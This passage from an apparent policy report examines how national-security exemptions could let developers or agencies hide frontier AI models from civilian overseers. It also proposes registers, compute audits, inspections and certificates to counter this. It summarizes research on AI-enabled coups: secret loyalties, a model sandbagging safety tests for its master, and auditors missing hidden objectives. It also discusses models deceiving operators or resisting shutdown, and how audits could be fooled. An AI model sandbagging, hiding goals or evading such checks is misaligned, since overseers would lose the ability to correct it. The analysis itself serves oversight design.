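#### The secret results

The trial judge also ruled that the EPA had to publish the reports unless the president granted an exemption. Clinton granted one in September 1995, but it covered only rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. The site still had to comply with the rest of the waste law. Presidents renewed the exemption (e.g. White House, 2002).

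The lawsuit against the Air Force failed. The Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, claimed the state-secrets privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force relied on the "mosaic theory", which holds that individually harmless facts can together reveal a secret. Waste residues, for example, might reveal the materials in a secret aircraft. The Ninth Circuit read the classified explanations, accepted the claim and upheld the dismissal. In November 1998, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

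No court decided whether the burning took place or made anyone ill. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation but had closed it by the time of the appeal. Groom Lake is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than Rocky Flats, but stronger evidence that secrecy can keep the public from finding out whether wrongdoing occurred.

Judge Wallace Tashima agreed with the outcome but objected to letting the Air Force rely on the privilege as well as the exemption. Under RCRA, the president must take responsibility for secrecy, renew the decision every year and tell Congress. A department head who claims the privilege has none of these duties. The majority replied that the privilege protects evidence in lawsuits, while the exemption relieves a site of its duties under RCRA. Tashima's argument is persuasive when both protect the same information, as they did here.

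The EPA was also less independent than a regulator outside the executive branch would have been. The same team of Justice Department lawyers defended both the EPA and the Air Force, and the EPA appealed the ruling that it had to publish its own reports. The workers objected to the shared lawyers, but the court found no reason to disqualify the team.

### What exposed cases can prove

Officials and contractors have used lawful secrecy to withhold important information, sometimes from overseers who were entitled to it. But five cases do not show how often this happens, because outsiders know neither how many secret programmes there have been nor how likely concealment is to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 500 programmes and that five became scandals. If half of all concealment is eventually exposed, ten programmes (2%) hid something, but if only one case in 50 is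 exposed, 250 programmes (50%) hid something.

The public record also contains little about secret programmes that were run well. If the managers of a classified aircraft programme kept to its budget and reported honestly, there would be no special inquiry. Anyone who studies secrecy through inquiries and lawsuits will therefore read mostly about failures.

The kind of secret also affects how likely it is to be exposed. Rocky Flats and Groom Lake involved hazardous waste and workers who could describe what they had seen. The A-12 had a first-flight date that the contractors could not postpone indefinitely without explanation. SHAMROCK left fewer traces and lasted much longer, although one case cannot establish a pattern.

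Unclassified programmes also conceal things. Companies with no secret contracts have broken environmental laws, and the Pentagon set up independent cost analysis in the 1970s because overruns kept surprising it. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require comparing secret programmes with similar open ones. The A-12 comes closest to such a test, because the office that routinely checked other large contracts could not check this one until it gained access. But the A-12's managers also ignored warnings from people who already had access.

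Some of these cases also predate important reforms, so they may overstate the present risk. But the post-2001 programme began after Congress had created the intelligence committees and the surveillance court. Reporting rules can also lapse, as the requirement for annual Pentagon reports on special access programmes did. The cases are more useful for identifying weaknesses, such as a contractor's control over the information its overseers receive, than for estimating the chance that a particular AI programme is hiding something.

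### How copyable software differs

The EPA's inspectors could travel to Groom Lake and examine the site named in the lawsuit. A developer or agency can copy a model's weights to another network while leaving the originals in place, so inspectors who tested one copy might not learn that others existed, or that someone had trained one of them further. Arms-control inspectors counting missiles have an easier task. SHAMROCK is the closest precedent among the five cases, because the NSA could take copies of telegrams without interrupting their delivery.

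Running a copied model also takes fewer people than operating a weapons plant, so there may be fewer witnesses. Misusing the model need not leave waste or damage near the computers that run it. Logs could provide evidence, but the people who control the network may also control the logs.

Training a new frontier model is more like developing an aircraft, because it requires a great deal of money, computing equipment and electricity, which leave records with suppliers and accountants. It should therefore be harder to hide than what an agency does with its copy of a publicly known model.

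Copying models can also make oversight easier. Inspectors could not recover waste that had burned at Groom Lake years earlier, but an agency could preserve an exact copy of each model it used, along with its settings and records. A cleared overseer could then test the model years later without interrupting the agency's work. For this to work, agencies would need a duty to keep the copies and records, since an agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny could delete them, just as the telegraph companies chose to keep no documents.

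## Could a developer or an agency use these exemptions to hide a model?

A developer cannot lawfully hide a frontier model from every civilian overseer just by calling it national-security work. An agency can hide much more, because it can classify the fact that a model exists. Three hypothetical cases show the difference. In each, the developer is a large company based in California that also sells models in the EU. In the first two, its customer is the defence ministry of an EU country.

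The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training compute, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

### A released model trained further for a ministry

Suppose the developer has released a model trained with 4×10^26 FLOP. It then spends another 2×10^25 FLOP training a copy for the ministry, using military documents and relaxing some safeguards. The extra training uses only 5% as much compute as the original, but twice the amount above which the EU would presume that a new model carries systemic risk.

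The EU would probably not treat the ministry's copy as a new model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, is always part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore does not have to notify the AI Office again. It still has to manage the risks of the released model, but whether it must do the same for the ministry's copy depends on whether Article 2(3) exempts models as well as systems.

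The rules change if the ministry does the training itself. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is about 1.3×10^26 FLOP. The ministry's 2×10^25 is less than a sixth of that. But Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier uses a fallback threshold if it cannot know or estimate the original figure. For models with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, and the ministry would use six times that amount.

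On paper, then, a ministry might have to notify the Commission if it did not know how much compute the developer had used, but not if it did. In practice, it would probably cite Article 2(3) in either case, since that article protects the member states' powers over national security. The thresholds also come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding.

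California instead adds the developer's later training to the original run, for a total of 4.2×10^26 FLOP, but the model was already above the threshold. The outcome depends on whether the copy is a "substantially modified version", which the developer judges under its own published framework. Compute is a poor guide to this because a little training can change a model's behaviour considerably, for example by removing its refusals.

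| Overseer | What the developer owes | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No new notification; continuing duties for the released model, which may extend to the copy | The Commission's guidelines on a model's lifecycle; Article 2(3) |
| California | A public transparency report if the copy is substantially modified; confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use | SB 53, section 22757.12(c) and (d) |
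| NSA | Nothing, though the developer may volunteer the copy for testing | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) |
| Congress | Nothing, unless a committee demands information | 10 U.S.C. 119, which covers only Pentagon programmes |

California's national-security exceptions would not help this developer much. The California Legislature excluded the lawful activity of "the federal government", gave precedence to contracts with "a federal government entity", and allowed redactions to protect "the national security of the United States". A European ministry's secrets do not obviously qualify for any of these. The developer could argue that exposing an ally's capabilities would also harm American security, but it would have to make that argument for each redaction.

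### A model built for the ministry alone

Suppose the developer trains a new model with 4×10^26 FLOP and supplies it only to the ministry. That is 40 times the EU threshold and four times California's. If training took 100 days at a steady pace, the model would pass the EU threshold on the third day and California's on the 25th. If the EU's two-week notification duty applied, the developer would have to notify by about day 17 at the latest, and probably earlier, because it would have known the size of the run from the start.

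Whether the duty applies depends on whether an exclusion written for "AI systems" also covers the models inside them, which is unsettled. The duty is clearer in California, where the developer must publish a report by the time it delivers the model, because the model is new and the ministry is a third party.

The answers change almost completely if the customer is the Pentagon.

| Overseer | Owed if the customer is an EU ministry | Owed if the customer is the Pentagon | Deciding provision |
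|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Notification and risk management, if Article 2(3) exempts only systems; otherwise nothing | Nothing, if the model never reaches the EU market | AI Act, Article 2(3) for the ministry and Article 2(1) for the Pentagon |
| California | A public report; confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use | The same summaries; a public report unless the contract forbids it | SB 53, sections 22757.12 and 5(d) |
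| NSA | Nothing | Nothing under the voluntary scheme, though it may know of the model as part of the Defense Department | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
| Congress | Nothing, unless a committee demands information | Notice from the Pentagon 30 days before the work starts, if it is a special access programme | 10 U.S.C. 119 |

A European ministry might therefore be able to keep a model secret under EU law but not under California law. California's attorney general seems very unlikely to sue to expose an ally's secret model, and the federal government might well intervene if that happened. Still, the developer would take a legal risk for its European customer that it would not have to take for the Pentagon.

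### When the developer also uses the model

The EU exemption depends on the word "exclusively", but a developer that builds a powerful model for one customer will be tempted to use it elsewhere. It could have the model write code for its commercial products or produce training data for its next chatbot.

Either use would be civilian, so the Act would apply to it under recital 24, even if it lasted only a week. The ministry's own use would still be exempt, but the developer would have to make sure its civilian use complied with the Act.

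Testing the model before delivery is different because the Act separately exempts testing and development before release, and testing whether the model can read satellite images for the ministry arguably serves a military purpose anyway. The difficult cases are those in between, such as research on the ministry's model that also improves the developer's commercial training methods.

Even if a developer loses the exemption, the AI Office may still learn nothing, because the developer's use may fall outside the Act for another reason, such as taking place entirely in California. Under the definition that Pistillo analyses, a company puts a system into service through its own use only if that use is "in the Union". The AI Office would therefore have a much stronger claim to information if the developer's staff in Dublin used the model than if only staff in San Francisco did.

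A supplier could avoid these problems by separating its military and civilian work. As Verfassungsblog points out, companies that serve both markets may have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that need not. That is expensive if each type needs its own frontier model, so a developer has a financial reason to use one model for both, which would bring the model back under the civilian rules.

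### A national-security claim with no customer

In the last case, the developer trains a model with 4×10^26 FLOP and uses it internally for six months. The developer tells anyone who asks that the model is national-security work, although no agency has commissioned it.

| Overseer | What the developer owes | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Uncertain, because the Act may not cover internal models; the national-security claim does not help | "Exclusively" in Article 2(3); the rules on placing models on the market |
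| California | About two confidential summaries of any risk assessments over the six months; no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | SB 53, section 22757.12(d) and (e) |
| NSA | Nothing, though the developer may ask whether the model qualifies for testing | Executive Order 14409, section 3(b) |
| Congress | Nothing automatically, but the developer has no classified information to withhold from a subpoena | Congress's power to investigate |

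The claim achieves almost nothing in California, because there is no federal activity to exclude and no federal contract to override the law. The redaction right also doesn't cover the summaries. The state could seek a penalty if the claim misled the public about catastrophic risk. However, the maximum of $1 million per violation may not deter the company, since it is only 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

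The European position is less clear if the developer really intends to sell the model to armed forces and uses it for nothing else. In 2022, ECNL complained that a draft of the Act did not settle whether the military exemption covered systems that private companies built without prior public procurement. The final wording does not mention whether a system must be commissioned. A company might therefore qualify before it has a customer, provided the military purpose is real and exclusive. A company that uses the model for its everyday work cannot meet that condition.

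Employees are the people most likely to expose a false claim. Because no agency has classified the model, the secrecy rules that bind cleared staff do not apply to it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel through which employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious concerns and receive monthly updates on the investigation. Those employees may also report to the state's attorney general, who must send the legislature an anonymised summary of such reports each year, starting in 2027.

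These protections address a problem that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described before the law existed. In one of the paper's scenarios, employees believe that an unreleased model threatens national security but do not know whom to contact in government.

### Developers, agencies and cooperation between them

A developer cannot classify its own model, so it can benefit from the national-security rules only by working with a government partner or making a false claim. To hide a model from a civilian overseer, it would have to do things that are mostly already illegal, such as withholding a required report or lying about risk.

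An agency that lawfully classifies a model's existence breaks no rule by not telling California or the AI Office about it. The agency acts wrongly if it also hides the model from the congressional committees and inspectors general who are entitled to know, or if it classifies the model to conceal a violation of law.

A developer could also falsely claim that an intelligence agency had commissioned a model, and the agency's ordinary secrecy could keep the lie from being exposed. If California asked the agency about the claim, it might refuse to confirm or deny it, whether or not the claim was true. A congressional intelligence committee would be more likely to get an answer.

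The most worrying possibility for civilian overseers is that a developer and an agency cooperate to hide a model. The developer might want to avoid publishing embarrassing test results, and the agency might want to keep a capability to itself. Under California's law, the terms of their contract could relieve the developer of its duty to publish, and neither party would have to tell the state. The telegraph companies and the NSA kept a similar arrangement secret for 30 years.

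This kind of cooperation does not require bad faith. The agency might assume that the developer had dealt with the state regulators, and the developer might assume that the agency had briefed Congress, so each would have a plausible reason not to ask.

| Who keeps the model secret | What civilian overseers could miss | What would still show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The model's abilities before release, and how the company uses it | Confidential risk summaries; complaints from employees |
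| Agency alone, by training its own copy | The new version, its abilities and its uses | The original model and its published risk assessment |
| Developer and agency together | The model's existence, once the agency has it | Any earlier summaries of internal risk; spending on chips and data centres |

Cooperation between a developer and an agency is hard to detect because most overseers see only one of them. California can question the developer but not the agency, and an inspector general mainly sees the agency. Congress has the best chance of comparing their accounts, since its committees control the agency's budget and can subpoena the developer.

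### Could a hidden model help someone seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a few people take control of a state, even an established democracy. They reason that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking could replace many of these people.

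The paper identifies three sources of danger. Leaders might deploy AI systems that openly obey them instead of the law or their institution. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the government while working for that person. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

National-security exemptions matter most when they could help a few people get exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson and his co-authors expect companies to withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public, often for good reasons. Heads of state and military leaders could demand access on national-security grounds, and chief executives could do so to make themselves more productive. As AI took over the work of AI researchers, fewer employees would need access, and the leaders who still had it might be able to hide how capable their systems had become.

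Secret loyalties would make hiding easier. A model could deliberately do badly in safety tests on its master's instructions, so an overseer who knew the model existed might still misjudge it. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams that could study its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. If a developer refused to give auditors the training data on national-security grounds, the auditors would be in the same position as the team that failed.

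The argument is about future systems. When Davidson and colleagues published it in April 2025, they thought that AI was too limited to help much with a coup, and that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. They illustrate the danger with fictional scenarios and make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They argue that the possible harm is severe enough to prepare for, and that safeguards take time to build.

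### What the argument implies for government projects

Some American commentators and a congressional commission have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI that would combine frontier development in one programme. Davidson and colleagues think such a project would make a coup more likely. The project would have fewer rivals with comparable systems and no commercial pressure to share its best models with customers. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single secret loyalty or security flaw could affect all of their AI. Outside auditors might also know too little about the project's methods to check its work.

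They acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing between companies, invest more in safety and protect its models better from foreign spies. They therefore recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does centralise, they want legislative committees and courts to oversee the project, and ideally allied nations too. They warn that a project inside government may not share information with the legislature by default, so legislators should request it or make disclosure mandatory.

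The paper describes a supplier's contract terms as a durable safeguard because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may be unable to rewrite a contract by itself but can make refusal very expensive for the supplier. The paper also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and the Pentagon's agreements since then with eight firms are a step in that direction.

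### Vetting, logs and witnesses

One reply to the argument is that classified work has safeguards that many companies lack. Investigators vet the staff, and secure networks record what people do. A large programme also involves engineers, testers, lawyers and contracting officers, any of whom could report a crime to an inspector general. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar measures, including logging the use of powerful models, requiring several people to approve sensitive access, and dividing development between teams.

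This reply is strong as long as people do most of the work. Someone who wanted to misuse a secret model today would need many others to run it, any of whom could complain. But a security clearance mainly shows that a person can be trusted with secrets, so it is less useful against a senior official who abuses his authorised access. Logs deter such an official only if someone outside his chain of command reads them.

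The reply also assumes that there will be human witnesses, whom the paper expects AI to replace. If AI systems did the engineering, testing and monitoring, a programme might need only a handful of cleared people, and its leader might have chosen all of them. Overseers can therefore take less comfort from vetting and witnesses when a programme employs fewer people.

### How visible is a large training run?

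Another reply is that nobody can train a frontier model without others noticing. Davidson and his co-authors use a projection in which an H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 2×10^15 operations a second and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work. At that rate, a training run of 4×10^26 operations would need about 58,000 chips for 100 days. Chip suppliers, electricity companies and hundreds of employees would probably know that a large project was under way, but they might not know its purpose.

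The 2×10^25 FLOP of extra training in the first case would need only about 2,900 of the same chips for 100 days. An overseer who looked only for unusually large training runs could find a new frontier model but would miss a government variant like this one.

Large runs will also become less conspicuous as companies buy more chips. According to the same projection, the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030. It could then repeat the 4×10^26 run in under an hour and a half. Training the most capable models of 2030 would presumably take far more compute and might still be noticeable, but a run the size of the one in these examples would not be.

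Better training methods have a similar effect. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer could match the 4×10^26 FLOP model with about 1.3×10^26 FLOP after one year and 4.4×10^25 after two. The second figure is below California's threshold, so an equally capable model could fall outside the state's law without any exemption.

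Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The legislature would still have to adopt any change.

### Ordinary company secrecy

The exemptions may also matter less than they appear to, because companies keep models secret without them. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4 internal for months. Davidson and colleagues also note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, and that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but still had not released it the following April.

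This is a good reason not to blame the exemptions for every hidden model. It does not answer the argument about coups, since a company leader who secretly controls a powerful model is one of the dangers the paper describes. A delay of a few months could also matter more in the future. The paper cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research.

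But commercial secrecy is easier to end than classification. A company can choose to answer a regulator's questions about an unreleased model, and a court or legislature can compel it to. Most commercial models eventually reach customers because companies want to sell them. An agency may never release a classified model, and staff who told a civilian regulator about it could be committing a crime.

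### Known cases

No classified deployment described in public so far is a documented case of a developer or agency using these exemptions to hide a frontier model's existence. Anthropic has discussed Claude Gov in open court filings, and OpenAI announced its own classified service. The NSA's reported use of Mythos for offensive cyber operations comes closer, because the public learned of it from a newspaper. But Anthropic had already announced Mythos, so only the agency's use of the model was secret.

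The Mythos example is closer to the first hypothetical case than to the second. Civilian overseers knew the model existed and could ask its developer about the commercial version, but they had no comparable way to find out whether the NSA had changed its copy or what the agency had learned by using it.

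## How could overseers account for secret models without exposing secrets?

Arms-control inspectors regularly check sites and materials that governments want to keep partly secret. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they may enter a military site where the host has covered its equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can keep count of the uranium in a navy submarine that it is not allowed to inspect. Five designs for overseeing secret AI models use similar methods, but none of the AI laws described so far contains any of them in full.

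### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Any member state may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the treaty organisation's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

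The host and the inspectors then negotiate what the inspectors may see, a process the convention calls managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, so that the inspectors learn nothing about other substances. It may also limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose.

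In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report describes what they found and how much access they had, so other states learn about any obstruction.

Britain tried out such inspections at its own military sites while states were negotiating the treaty. But by 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access works when the host has something to hide. The 1998 US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

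The 108-hour limit would be far too long for AI. Chemical production leaves traces that inspectors can still find after several days, while an agency could delete a model's weights in minutes. Inspectors of AI systems would therefore depend much more on records made before they arrived.

### Paragraph 14 and naval reactors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but does not forbid them to build nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA checks that these countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 14 of its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, lets a state withdraw material from these checks for a permitted military use:

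1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use it in nuclear explosives.
2. The state and the IAEA agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which the checks will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and of any exports.
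4. The checks resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the timing and reporting arrangements, but it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. The EU's AI Act does not require a comparable notice or count for exempt systems.

No state had used paragraph 14 by 2025. Australia is likely to be the first to use it, because the United States and Britain agreed in 2021 to help it acquire submarines that run on weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for a bomb, and outside estimates put the fuel in one such submarine at several hundred kilograms.

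China argues that paragraph 14 does not cover the transfer of weapons-grade uranium from a nuclear-armed state to one without nuclear weapons, and that all the IAEA's members should decide the terms. Australia and its partners reply that the treaty allows naval reactors and that the terms are for Australia and the IAEA to settle. They add that the reactors will arrive sealed and never need refuelling, and that Australia will not enrich uranium.

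Brazil raises a different problem because it enriches its own uranium. Its safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency provides for "special procedures" when a country uses nuclear material for propulsion. Brazil opened talks on these procedures in 2022. One difficulty is deciding when the military activity begins. Inspectors can follow the uranium through the fuel factory if the activity begins when the fuel enters the submarine, but they lose sight of it earlier if the activity begins at the factory.

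In 2004, Brazil argued with the IAEA over screens it had put around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. They reached a compromise that let inspectors see more of the surrounding equipment while the centrifuges stayed largely hidden.

An AI law would face Brazil's problem too. If a developer trains a model for a defence ministry, the exemption could begin when training starts or only when the model is delivered, and a regulator could learn a great deal between those two points. A model is also harder to account for than uranium because it can be copied.

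### Declaring that a model exists

The five designs differ in how much a civilian overseer would receive.

| Design | What the civilian overseer receives | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of existence | A reference number, a date and a range for training compute | Purpose, customer, training data and abilities |
| Compute total | All training compute, with one figure for the classified share | The number and nature of the classified runs |
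| Yes-or-no inspection | Answers to a few fixed questions | Everything the inspectors saw |
| Certificate of exclusive use | A date, an expiry date and the office that signed | The use itself |
| Equal safety tests | Confirmation that the tests took place, and perhaps whether the model passed | The tasks, the detailed results and the model |

Under the simplest design, a developer would enter each frontier model, including any made only for a government, in a confidential register. The entry could contain a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, but changing even one of them produces a different hash. A cleared overseer could later use the hash to check that a model is the one the developer registered.

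Governments already publish some counts of secrets. The US patent office, for example, has disclosed how many inventions are under secrecy orders (several thousand) without describing them. A register of AI models would be more revealing because it would have far fewer entries. If a small company with one known customer registered its first model, a foreign spy could guess from the entry whom the model was for. An agency could reduce this risk by delaying the entry or letting a body with security clearance hold it.

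A developer could evade the register by leaving a model out, though that would mean breaking the law instead of using an exemption. An agency could evade it more easily by training its own copy further, unless the law also required agencies to register models. The hash would not help inspectors find an unregistered model, because they can only use it to identify a copy they already have.

### A compute total with a classified share

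Paragraph 14 suggests a second design. Each developer would report the total compute it used for training that year, list its civilian runs, and give a single figure for classified work. An official with security clearance would check that figure against the contracts and certify it. If the civilian runs and the classified figure did not add up to the total, the overseer could ask why.

The total needs checking, because a developer could report a secret training run as ordinary use of its products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. One method it describes is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but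 not what it is computing.

At a large company, small errors in an auditor's estimate could still hide a large model. Suppose a developer runs 500,000 H100 chips for a year, at the speed assumed for the training runs in the previous section. An auditor who assumes that 40% of the chips' capacity goes to useful work would estimate a total of about 1.26×10^28 operations. A secret run of 4×10^26 operations would be only about 3% of that. If the true share of useful work were 38%, the estimate would be too high by about 6.3×10^26 operations, which is more than the entire secret run. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty at plants that process uranium in bulk, where small measurement errors can add up to a significant amount of material.

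An agency could avoid the scheme by training on its own chips, and a dishonest official could certify a commercial run as classified. Belfield also acknowledges that rules based on compute would be less useful if developers could spread training across many sites.

Developers have their own commercial reasons to object. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Developers could still report such information confidentially to a regulator, and California already receives summaries of internal risk this way.

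### Inspectors who answer yes or no

Inspectors with security clearances could visit a classified site and tell the civilian overseer only whether the developer or agency had complied. They might report, for example, whether the register lists every model at the site that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspection of Groom Lake shows that a civilian agency can send cleared staff into a highly secret site.

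Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed this idea for nuclear warheads in the Trilateral Initiative. An instrument would measure a sealed container and keep the measurements behind an "information barrier". The inspector would see only a signal indicating, for example, whether the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The three parties demonstrated prototypes but never put the system into use. One difficulty was that the host had to be sure the instrument would not leak secrets, while the inspector had to be sure the host had not rigged it.

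For AI, the equivalent of the sealed instrument could be a standard test that runs on the classified network and reports only whether the model passed. But enough yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot, because 20 of them can distinguish between more than a million possibilities. The parties would therefore have to agree on a short list of questions in advance and limit the overseer's follow-up questions.

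Inspectors may also need an answer other than "yes" or "no". If an agency kept them out of one building, "no violation found" would be true but misleading. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by having inspectors describe the access they received. AI inspectors could also be allowed to answer "unable to determine".

The agency controls the site, so it could show inspectors an approved model while it used another elsewhere. It could also deny them access by deciding that they had no need to know. A civilian overseer who received only a "yes" from the inspectors could not detect either problem and would have to rely on their competence and independence. Inspections would be more reliable if the inspectors did not work for the agency and could choose at random which computers to examine.

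### A certificate of exclusive use

Under the fourth design, a named official would have to sign a dated certificate before a system's first exempt use, confirming that the system meets the requirement in Article 2(3) of the AI Act that it be used "exclusively" for national security. The certificate would identify the system by its register number and expire after, say, a year, and a security-cleared court or parliamentary committee could review it. The AI Office would learn only that a certificate existed, when it expired and which office had signed it.

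Requiring a signed certificate would end some abuses at once. A developer with no government customer could not claim the exemption because no official would sign its certificate. If the developer began to use the model for its own products, the certificate would lapse, just as the IAEA's checks resume when nuclear material returns to peaceful use. The AI Act already treats such a system as civilian under recital 24, but the certificate would give investigators a date and a signature to compare with the developer's records.

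The security risk would be low, since the certificate need not describe the use. The office's name could reveal something if only one of its teams worked with AI, but the ministry could then sign instead.

An official willing to stretch the definition of national security could defeat the certificate's purpose by signing one for routine border checks. Expiry dates do not prevent this if officials renew certificates without thinking, a danger with any annual exemption. The reviewing body would need the power to cancel a certificate and would have to inspect the system itself in at least some cases.

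### The same safety tests for government variants

Under the fifth design, the developer would check what a government variant can do by running the same safety tests on it as on its civilian models before delivery. But some variants are meant to fail those tests. For example, a civilian model should refuse to break into a foreign network, while an agency may have bought its variant to do that.

A workable rule would have to distinguish behavior the agency ordered from behavior nobody wants. The agency could give written approval for a model that scores poorly on refusing to help with cyberattacks, but not for one that deceives its operators or resists shutdown. The civilian overseer might then learn that the secret model had passed the tests for loss of control and that an agency had waived some other tests.

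*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a document that could record these decisions. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any later event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. Ortega designed this for public models, so the claims for a government variant would have to allow for the dangerous things the customer had asked it to do.

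Congress has already told the Pentagon to have a team write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, under section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If the framework used some of the same tests as civilian evaluators, the results could be compared, but Pentagon officials would still be judging models that the Pentagon wants.

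The tests would pose little security risk if the developer ran them before the model reached a classified network. They would miss any later changes, so an agency could defeat the rule by training the model further after delivery. Tests of a finished model can also miss dangers that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A commander could object that a week of retesting is too long during a war. An emergency exception that postponed the tests but still required them would meet that objection.

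### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed regular reports from the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. They introduced their bill, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has.

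*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require suppliers to report who has access to their models' weights and training, any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, and any case in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted on its own. Suppliers would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report incidents that threaten national security, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report material weaknesses or worrying behaviour.

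All of these reports would go to the Pentagon. After a 72-hour notice, the defence secretary would have seven days to inform the two Armed Services committees, but the bill provides no similar notice for civilian regulators, so it would not directly help California or the AI Office. It could help cleared overseers, because an inspector general could compare a supplier's certified statements with what later happened. There would be no such statements for a variant the Pentagon trained itself, because the duty to report falls on the supplier.

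The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and there is no public sign that the committee has acted on it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, although the senators could reintroduce it. Congress could also include its contents in the annual defence authorisation act. In a television appearance described in Fox's *sen jim banks warns of chinese insider threats in us ai labs*, Banks discussed reporting rules for that act. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) offered suppliers only voluntary guidance on insider threats.

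In mid-November, the authorisation act for 2027 faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future", according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), with Democrats about to take over both chambers. The House draft, as summarised by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a separate Pentagon programme for reporting and tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This programme would also keep the information within the department unless Congress or the Pentagon chose to share it.

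### Would embedded evaluators see classified work?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has since given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

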